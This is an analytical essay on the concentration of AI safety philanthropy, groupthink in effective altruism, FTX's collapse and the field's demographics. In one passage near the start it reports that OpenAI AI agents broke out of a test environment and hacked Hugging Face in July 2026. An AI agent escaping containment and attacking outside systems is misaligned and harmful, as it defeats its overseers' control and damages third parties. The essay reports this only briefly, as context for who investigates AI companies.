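Grantmakers have the most obvious power to set the field's direction. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grantseekers and donors, Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications. In September 2026 it began inviting founders to start new AI safety organisations and gave them a list of projects it wanted to fund. The list saves applicants from guessing, but it may also lead fewer of them to propose other projects.

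Individual grantmakers also have a lot of influence. According to the recruitment notice *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of Coefficient's AI staff would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. That figure is plausible, though recruiters have reason to overstate a job's importance. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $23 million per person.

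Well-known researchers and writers lead by deciding which arguments newcomers read first. Some now also help decide who gets funding. Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, relies on 15 part-time evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and the blogger Scott Alexander.

Executives at AI companies direct their own safety staff and can also choose which outsiders examine their systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI itself brought in researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two respected safety organisations, to investigate.

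None of these people can give orders to the whole field. A researcher Coefficient turns down can ask another funder or take a university job, so Coefficient's power depends on how good those alternatives are.

### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund's table covers 13 funders. The 2026 figures are estimates, and several of the 2025 ones are too.

| Funder | Description | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
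|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | Not given | 100 |
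| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz's in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund that started in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | 17 | 53 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

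Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total and will give about 54% of the 2026 total if the estimates hold. The 72% is slightly too high because the table omits Astralis, which spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis spent $30 million in 2025, Coefficient's share was still 69%.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, *H*, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. A single funder gives an *H* of 1, and four equal funders give 0.25. For the whole table, *H* falls from 0.54 in 2025 to 0.33 in 2026. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from 1.8 to 3.0, though the table lists 13 funders.

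The table counts some money twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, a training organisation that also makes grants. AISTOF gives partly through Manifund's website. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced in August, passed most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons. This overlap is at most about $16 million in 2026 and $2 million in 2025, and removing it barely changes the shares.

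Counting by donor makes slightly more difference. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round, and he offered Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. Moving both sums to Coefficient's row, after removing the overlap, raises its 2026 share to 56% and *H* to 0.35. But Coefficient also directs other donors' money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give.

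Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025 is lower than Manifund's. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. Manifund added up the published grants of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. With the lower figure, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 69%.

The gap for 2026 is much larger. By October, Coefficient's public lists showed only $287 million in grants from the two funds. Manifund names three more grants missing from the lists, worth at least $240 million, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. If Coefficient committed nothing else all year and every other funder met its estimate, Coefficient's share would be 38%. That is surely too low, because Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. However, Coefficient expects to commit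 the $1 billion in 2026, and some of its grants cover two or three years, so grantees will spend some of that money later.

Counting government and company money would lower all these percentages. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund's table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If governments and companies together spent $1 billion in 2026, to pick a round number, Coefficient's share would fall from 54% to 35%.

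But independent safety organisations can't apply for the money Anthropic spends on its own staff, so the philanthropic total is more relevant to them. Coefficient gives about half of that total or more. Executives at an AI company matter much more to its employees than any grantmaker does. A university researcher may be able to avoid depending on either grantmakers or company executives by applying to a government programme.

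### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can make a field more uniform without changing anyone's mind, by paying some people and not others. The best evidence that this matters is Coefficient's own admission, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that research independently. A field with only one funder would have had to wait for that funder to notice its mistake.

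Critics think some of the gaps are deliberate. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, answered complaints about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, but that his team had found few promising projects in years of looking.

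Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and started Lightcone Commons, replied that Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funders' earlier choices. He also thought that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such organisations. Both men could be right, because founders who expect a refusal don't apply, and the funder then sees a shortage of good projects. Studying rejected applications wouldn't settle the argument, because those founders never applied. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider more right-of-centre work, case by case, so researchers could now check whether more founders come forward.

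Muehlhauser also said that his colleagues often disagreed about grants and never decided them by majority vote. Coefficient has since made it easier for a grantmaker to act on a minority view. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets unusual ideas through and speeds up decisions, but fewer people can catch a mistake.

He later posted a list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised leading AI companies. Habryka spotted errors in it, which Muehlhauser corrected. The rest of the list shows that people can take the funder's money and still criticise AI companies. A harder test would be whether grantees criticise the funder, or argue that the danger from AI is small. Habryka thought that openly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could well hurt a person's chances of a grant. He had a stake in this, since his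 own organisation had lost some of its funding.

### Guessing what funders want

Researchers may also adjust their work to suit a funder without being asked. The best-known case concerns *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper by Cremer and Kemp about the study of existential risk in general. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's methods were inadequate and might even increase the risk. They wanted researchers to consider a wider range of values, define their terms more precisely and use better tools to assess risks.

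According to the forum post *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, several senior people tried to stop the paper from appearing, largely because they feared it would offend powerful funders. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that the dispute had lost them friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some colleagues who agreed with them asked them not to mention it. More than 20 people reviewed the paper before publication. Cremer and Kemp thought the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism, which resembles the result of the experiments in which group identity mattered more than friendship.

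Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funders were justified, and nobody has shown that a funder tried to block the paper or punished them for it. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he was keen to fund this kind of criticism and would look at proposals within weeks. But people who feared losing a grant could have kept quiet even if every funder would have welcomed the criticism. Cremer and Kemp's account is also only one side of a bitter dispute, and some of the reviewers may simply have thought the paper was bad.

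Some evidence also comes from a funder. In a 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' decision to stop funding several areas, Habryka said the change had made people more guarded. A commenter who is almost certainly Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, though he was relying on Habryka's impression of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt. He said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it. The comment no longer shows his name because he deleted his account, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*.

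Funders sometimes act on what people say in public. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher after learning that he had made public statements it found objectionable. SFF did not say the statements concerned his research, and most funders would find some public statements unacceptable. But applicants who don't know what a funder would object to may avoid saying things it would have accepted.

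Fear of funders mostly makes researchers comply without giving up their doubts. Newcomers may never form those doubts, because they see only the published work and can't tell which objections it omits.

### Who pays for training?

Coefficient also funds much of the path into the field. It has supported the mentoring programme MATS, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and BlueDot, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient handed BlueDot its career-change grants programme. A newcomer could take a BlueDot course, use a BlueDot grant to leave their job and train at MATS, and then join an organisation that Coefficient funds. Coefficient would have at least partly funded each of these steps.

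Such a newcomer may not agree with Coefficient. MATS mentors work on different problems and disagree about which approaches are promising, and most trainees were probably worried about AI before they applied. The figures show how many people the money reaches but don't measure its effect on their opinions. Researchers could measure that effect by comparing trainees with applicants who narrowly missed a place, asking both groups a year later which safety problems they think matter most.

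Without these programmes, far fewer people could enter the field, and those who did might be more alike, since unpaid training favours people with savings and contacts. If conformity comes mainly from training, adding a second funder for MATS and BlueDot would reduce it more than cutting their budgets would.

### Will Anthropic's money change this?

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their holdings at about $99 billion, using the latest private share price. The shares began trading in November, and at the offering price the pledge was worth $112 billion. If the founders gave 1% of the pledge to AI safety each year, they would match Coefficient.

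The founders may never give that much. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the filing describes the pledges as non-binding statements of intent that the founders can withdraw. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own charitable fund. Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health.

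Whether thousands of new donors will end the field's dependence on one couple depends on who advises them. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes Coefficient as well placed to handle the new donations. If Anthropic employees with little spare time hand their money to Coefficient, the field will gain many donors without adding to the number of people who decide what to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes the same point and warns of groupthink, because many of the organisations that monitor Anthropic already employ people who share its staff's outlook.

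Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies, it and Good Ventures will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. These measures remove most of the financial motive to favour AI companies, but they don't change whom Coefficient's staff know or what they believe.

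The pessimistic view is that critics of Anthropic will come to depend on its shareholders for funding. Transformer expects most of the money to go to groups that test models, do alignment research or propose moderate policies, and little to groups that want to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient may think her campaign won't work, and a refusal would be consistent with either motive. Groups like hers may also find funding elsewhere, since Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

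Organisations that test AI models have the most to lose by accepting donations from Anthropic employees. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to require that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led the revision at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might review it. A reviewer might hesitate to publish a finding that would greatly reduce its donors' wealth, even if the gifts came from employees and not from Anthropic itself.

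METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been even stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. Transformer reported in March that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. A rule like METR's is easier to keep if an organisation can raise enough money elsewhere. At present that often means raising it from Coefficient, the largest funder, so avoiding dependence on AI companies can deepen dependence on Coefficient.

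TNW also points out that donations of AI companies' shares lose value when share prices fall. Canelakes reports that the value of the stock promised by Anthropic and its employees, excluding the founders', fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion between a Thursday and the following Monday. A crash might follow a serious AI accident, just when the public most wanted independent investigators. FTX's Future Fund, another large donor, disappeared suddenly when its parent company collapsed in 2022, though Anthropic earns its money from a real product. Safety organisations can protect themselves by asking for several years' money in advance and selling donated shares quickly.

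### Why more donors may not mean more independence

When funders tend to make the same errors, their combined judgement is less reliable than their number suggests, as it is for researchers. If funders are equally good at judging research and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the field's overall judgement is about as reliable as that of 1 / (*H* + (1 − *H*)*ρ*) equal and independent funders. At the 2026 value of *H*, 0.33, this is equivalent to three independent funders if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5.

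Splitting the same money among thousands of small donors would bring *H* close to zero, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would still count as only two independent funders. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety funders, and it probably varies a lot by subject. For example, two funders may agree that testing for biological weapons is worthwhile but disagree about whether to campaign for a pause.

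There are reasons to think it is well above zero. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is one of Lightcone Commons' evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation has hired senior staff from Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, though the one from Coefficient works on curing diseases. BlueDot introduces the new organisations it funds to Coefficient and Longview. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so each arrangement is sensible, but together they make one person's opinion of a project more likely to reach several funders.

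Funders also differ in ways that make their decisions less correlated. Macroscopic supports research on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. SFF spreads decisions about a few donors' money across about 40 people, giving each a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for small, quick grants.

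Cremer and Kemp wanted to break up the large funding bodies, and some people who advise donors would rather have two organisations of Coefficient's size than one twice as big. Coefficient has not offered to split, but it wants more funders in the field. It sometimes matches other donors' gifts to encourage grantees to find more supporters, and says that many of its top grantees want less than half their money from any one source. However, it also offers to choose projects for new donors, and those who accept will increase its influence more than the field's independence.

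With more independent funders, fewer good projects would go unfunded. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, three funders who decide separately will all reject it only about 3% of the time. But a harmful project would also have three chances at funding. If each funder has a 5% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. This risk matters in AI safety because a badly chosen project could help companies build more powerful systems or discredit the field with governments.

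Funders can reduce that danger by sharing their opinions of projects, but the more they share, the less independent their decisions become. SFF tried a compromise in 2026 by asking a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel could not veto proposals. Other funders could likewise consult one another about projects that might do serious harm, and keep their opinions of other projects private until each has decided.

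## What did the collapse of FTX reveal about insularity and dependence on donors?

Effective altruism lost one of its largest funders when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had known a leader of the movement for nine years, and several people had warned its leaders about him. Janis's conditions can be checked against this real failure, although the leaders had misjudged a person rather than a question about AI.

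### From Alameda to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill in 2013, while he was an undergraduate at MIT. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give his earnings away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity MacAskill co-founded. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Two donors from the movement supplied the first money. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

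In April 2018 Alameda's other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. In their notes for the meeting, they accused him of misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so they resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees. He founded FTX the following spring.

The FTX Future Fund, financed mainly by Bankman-Fried, announced its launch in February 2022. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised it. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes, including $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety. TIME does not give a separate total for AI safety. But *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique from January 2023, describes FTX and Open Philanthropy as having almost hegemonic control of funding in many areas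 of existential risk work.

FTX's collapse wiped out more than $8 billion of customers' money. The FTX Future Fund's team resigned within days. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

### What had people told the leaders?

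TIME reports that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They said Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Some of TIME's sources said the leaders had treated the warnings as an ordinary start-up quarrel. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019. But in 2022, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

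Nobody had warned the leaders about the fraud itself. Prosecutors said it began in 2019, and the people who left Alameda in 2018 told TIME they had not foreseen anything on that scale. One of them made the same point in West (2023), *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an inquiry was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill gave his side in April 2024, in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He wrote that he had heard Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed badly and always wanted to double down. But the investor closest to the dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and the people who left had predicted that the firm would fail, but it had made a fortune. By 2022 some former critics were advising the Future Fund, taking its grants or trading on FTX. Several people who had left or cut their investment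 checked this account and called it accurate.

A commenter noticed that MacAskill's list of complaints concerned competence, whereas TIME's sources had stressed ethics. The two accounts also differ about a phone call. A former Alameda engineer said MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay during the call, but MacAskill said he had since asked the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

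Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that legally housed CEA and about a dozen other projects, commissioned the main inquiry. Its law firm, Mintz, interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the work, confirmed the published summary, but EV kept the details private. The Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, also investigated. According to Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American arm after the collapse, the commission found no sign that EV had failed to manage conflicts of interest over FTX's money (*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, 2024).

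These findings clear EV's people of knowing about a crime, but they leave open whether the leaders took the earlier warnings seriously enough. CEA had looked into its relations with Alameda in 2019, but one person contacted at the time told TIME that MacAskill, a friend of Bankman-Fried, had helped to conduct that inquiry.

### Were Janis's conditions present?

| Condition | Documented | Inferred |
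|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | MacAskill and Bankman-Fried were friends, and Alameda recruited from the movement | Personal trust led leaders to discount the warnings |
| Insulation | People shared their doubts privately, and few heard all of them | Open discussion would have changed the leaders' minds |
| A dominant donor (the nearest of Janis's conditions is lack of impartial leadership) | Two of EV's trustees also held posts at Bankman-Fried's foundation | Hope of his money kept people quiet |
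| Lack of methodical procedures | EV had weak checks on donors and conflicts of interest | Better checks would have exposed him |

The best evidence that personal trust mattered comes from MacAskill, who says he was too quick to assume that anyone on "the EA team" was honest. This is trust in fellow members more than in friends, and it resembles the group identification that Hogg and Hains linked to groupthink. But Mac Aulay was also a senior member, and a source told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics at CEA. Her standing may have affected their trust in her more than her membership did.

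Janis's concept of insulation fits the case poorly, because the critics were insiders and the leaders heard them. Outsiders were often more impressed by Bankman-Fried than insiders were. One successful crypto investor with no link to the movement told MacAskill, "He is a god."

The movement was bad at pooling its members' doubts about FTX. In November 2021, a commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated that FTX's customers had a 10% chance each year of losing money. He had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own token. He told one person everything, but later found that they had forgotten most of it. Other people were busy, or nervous about sharing confidential information. Confidentiality was still a problem after the collapse. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *A personal reflection on SBF* but at first shelved it because much of it was second-hand and told to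 him in confidence.

Bankman-Fried's wealth doesn't easily explain why leaders dismissed the warnings in 2018, when he was a promising donor but not yet a billionaire. It may explain more about 2022. One early employee who kept quiet told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence discouraged criticism, especially from people who wanted jobs in the movement. Another commenter thought the return of former critics meant nothing, since it brought them closer to the money. This is a fair objection to counting their grants as evidence of trust, but it is weaker for those who kept their own savings on FTX.

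Weak procedures are the best-documented condition for groupthink. Before the collapse, EV had no chief executive, and its board rarely discussed its conflict-of-interest policy. EV had a policy for checking donors, but Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it. Some projects had spent FTX money they had not received.

Better checks might still have missed the fraud. Robinson thinks EV would have needed at least a financial audit by experts, but FTX had passed an audit, which was one reason the commenter who had worried in 2021 became less worried. A charity about to depend on FTX for millions of dollars could have asked who ran its board, risk department and finances. This simpler question might have helped more, because FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer.

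### Was it just fraud?

The strongest objection to blaming groupthink is that professional investors also missed the fraud. Firms such as Sequoia and BlackRock invested in FTX, and they had no friendships in effective altruism to protect. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave FTX a 1.3% chance of defaulting on any customer funds that year. People in effective altruism could have missed the fraud for the same reasons as these investors and forecasters.

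This argument is convincing about the theft but less so about the warnings. As a commenter on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) argued, people in the movement knew more about Bankman-Fried's character than the investors did. The movement also risked its reputation by holding him up as an example, whereas an investment firm can accept the risk of a dishonest founder as one bet among many.

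FTX's success showed that the people who left Alameda had been wrong to predict failure, but it was little evidence that they had been wrong about Bankman-Fried's honesty. One of them later wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat" once Bankman-Fried had made billions. People can confuse success with good character without any pressure to agree, and the investors may have done so.

An investigator could separate the two explanations by comparing how leaders handled similar complaints about donors they did not know. If they dismissed those complaints just as easily, poor procedures would be a sufficient explanation, whereas if they investigated strangers but took a friend's word, the personal tie mattered. Messages from 2018 to 2022 could also show when the doubters stopped objecting. Stopping after they learned what the leaders thought would fit groupthink, while stopping after FTX succeeded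 would fit ordinary error. Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, but EV says that publishing more could break confidences and waive legal protections.

On the public evidence, fraud explains why the leaders did not foresee the theft, and weak procedures explain much of why the warnings had no effect. Groupthink may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the failure.

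### What did the collapse cost?

AI safety organisations lost money they had been counting on, and some worried about having to return money they had already received. In November 2022, the projects of Effective Ventures (EV) included Longview, BlueDot and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Because these projects were legally part of EV, a claim over one project's grant threatened all of them. In *EV updates*, Robinson (2023) announced that EV had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

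EV's lawyers advised silence about FTX, so the people who knew most said little. For a few months, staff needed central approval for any public statement about it. Robinson thinks the policy may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but that it made it much harder for the community to work out what had happened.

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs effective altruism's regular survey, questioned 1,312 people in the movement about FTX's collapse. Their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before. Of the respondents, 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 25% had new concerns about its principles. In a smaller follow-up a year later, satisfaction was slightly lower still, and 46% wanted the community to change more than it had.

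Respondents who gave higher priority to long-term causes, which include AI risk, tended to be less concerned and to rate the movement's response more highly. They may have been more loyal to the movement or thought that a financial crime had little to do with their work. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and it probably missed people who had already left in disgust.

### "Doing EA Better"

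About ten people, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote *Doing EA Better*. They had drafted most of its 20,000 words before FTX collapsed. They argued that effective altruists were too alike, trusted leaders too much, ignored relevant disciplines and were susceptible to groupthink. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a proposal to rate a programme 12% higher, but resisted "deep" criticism of its basic methods or prominent members.

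Their most relevant example came from a contest for criticism of the movement, held before the collapse. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned about taking money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The essay did not win a prize. When a commenter gave further reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, readers heavily downvoted the comment, and the commenter eventually deleted it.

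Failing to win a prize is weak evidence of suppression, because the judges may have preferred other essays. The reaction to the comment is more troubling, since readers were rejecting specific doubts about a donor. But a few examples chosen by critics can't show how the movement usually treats criticism. A reader of *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, part of the same critique, replied that left-wing critics often failed to persuade people because their arguments were bad. Testing that claim would require people outside the movement to rate the arguments without knowing how members had received them.

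### Which reforms lasted?

After the collapse, EV began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. It also asked trustees to declare conflicts before each vote and made it easier to report concerns anonymously. Every trustee on its two boards was replaced, though not always because of FTX. By the time Robinson described the changes in 2024, the new checks had led at least one project to decide against approaching a donor.

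Robinson also concluded that the movement undervalued professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. Two commenters who had gone through EV's major problems were less sure. They found that outside experts had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many.

In late 2023 EV decided to make all its projects independent, which it expected to take up to two years. Separation protects each organisation from the others' donors, but it also leaves each one free to keep, change or drop EV's rules. There seems to be no public comparison of what they did in 2025 and 2026. The organisations could show this by publishing their current thresholds for checking donors and how often they have refused money. METR's ban on money from AI companies is useful for addressing conflicts of interest, but it would not uncover a fraudulent donor.

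The movement never held the wider public inquiry that some members wanted. Robinson reasonably objected that people with useful information had little reason to cooperate, and that Mintz's investigation and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000. He also doubted that an outsider's findings would persuade the community, partly because "our standards for evidence and reasoning are unusually high". That argument is weaker, because it could justify refusing any outside inquiry.

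### Does this say anything about AI safety research?

*Doing EA Better* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund saw the threat to the fund itself. He was therefore sceptical of their ability to predict threats to humanity. But Bankman-Fried was hiding the truth from people who trusted him, and failing to catch a liar is weak evidence of how well someone can judge an experiment. Most AI safety researchers also had no part in deciding whether to trust him.

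The case matters more for how the field judges AI companies. Funders and evaluators, some of whom have friends at those companies, have to decide whether executives will keep their promises. MacAskill says he thinks of FTX when considering how AI companies will behave. He now advises looking at a company's incentives and governance rather than trusting that good people run it. An evaluator could start by asking who can overrule the chief executive, a question FTX's grantees could also have asked about Bankman-Fried.

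## How alike are the people in the field, and does it matter?

Janis's homogeneity condition covers both social background and ideology. A shared background doesn't guarantee shared views, and people from ten different countries may still think alike if they all learned the subject from one reading list. Training should be considered separately because it affects which mistakes people know how to spot.

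### Social background

Nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers, so the best figures come from overlapping groups. The largest survey is Rethink Priorities' 2024 poll of 2,078 effective altruists. Among those who answered each question, 68.8% were men, 75% were White, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right. The median age was 31, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Many respondents work on global poverty or animal welfare, or only donate, so these figures describe a group from which AI safety recruits rather than the field itself.

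Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported a smaller survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Their company, AE Studio, recruited the respondents by posting on LessWrong. Most were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative.

Berg and colleagues describe the survey sample as 84% male but also report nine men for every woman. Both can be true if about 9% of respondents were women and about 7% were neither or did not say. If all the respondents who weren't men were women, the ratio would be closer to five to one. The sample therefore contained somewhere between 12 and 20 women, too few for a stable ratio. When AE Studio kept only people with more than six months' experience, the ratio fell to about five to one, but among those with more than a year's experience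 it was eight to one.

One reader suspected that the survey had mostly reached junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The survey is therefore a reasonable sample of alignment researchers who read LessWrong, but it would have missed those who avoid the forum.

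The training programme MATS gives a newer and larger set of figures in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* Of the 1,373 applicants for summer 2026 who gave their gender, 31% were women, as were 28% of the 107 who met the mentors' standard. Over the last four rounds, 8.2% of male applicants and 7.8% of female applicants met it, so there is little sign that the selection favours men. The mentors, who choose what newcomers work on, have been a less mixed group, with 12 men for every woman in the winter of 2023–24.

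The table compares these groups with two from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute.

| Group | Year | Sample | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 1,916 who gave their gender | 26% |
| Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey | 2024 | About 125 | 9–16% |
| MATS applicants | 2026 | 1,373 who gave their gender | 31% |
| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard | 2026 | 107 | 28% |
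| Leading AI authors and inventors in the US | 2025 | 220,520 | 28% |
| New US doctorates in AI software fields | 2024 | National degree records | 31% |

The share of women among people entering AI safety through MATS is about the same as elsewhere in AI. It was much lower among AE Studio's survey respondents, but that figure is two years old and comes from a small sample. The shortage of women in AI safety is therefore mostly shared with machine learning.

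AI safety probably differs more from the wider AI field in ethnicity and nationality. Only about a tenth of the effective altruists in the 2024 survey were Asian. Stanford HAI reports that at American universities, Asian students are overrepresented among graduates in AI software fields, and 55% of those who earned doctorates in these fields in 2024 were not US residents. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study in which 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

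These comparisons are rough, because most effective altruists are not safety researchers and nationality is not the same as ethnicity. But if the core of AI safety resembles effective altruism in this respect, it has few members from one of the largest groups of machine learning experts. This could affect its judgement on some questions more than others. For instance, a claim that Chinese companies would never agree to slow down will get less scrutiny if nobody in the discussion has worked for one.

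The political imbalance is within the range found among academics. People on the left outnumbered those on the right by about 16 to 1 in the survey of effective altruists and 17 to 1 in AE Studio's. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities, reviewed studies of academics since 2012 and found ratios between 2 to 1 and 82 to 1. Those studies cover academics in general, so the ratio among machine learning researchers may be lower.

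People on the right may also be more likely to leave effective altruism. Rethink Priorities could not trace 85% of the 79 right-of-centre people from its 2022 survey in its next survey, compared with 75% of those on the left. Chance could almost account for the gap in such a small group, and people who stop answering surveys have not necessarily left. Politics probably makes little difference to someone testing an interpretability method, but it matters more to those who advise governments on AI, since they have to guess how conservatives will respond to a proposal.

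### Training

Respondents to AE Studio's survey thought of the typical alignment researcher as someone with a scientific or technical background and unusual mathematical ability. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, and several asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. One wrote that the field was full of computer scientists who knew little about human nature. The same is true of most machine learning laboratories, but alignment researchers need other disciplines more because they are trying to work out what people want from AI systems.

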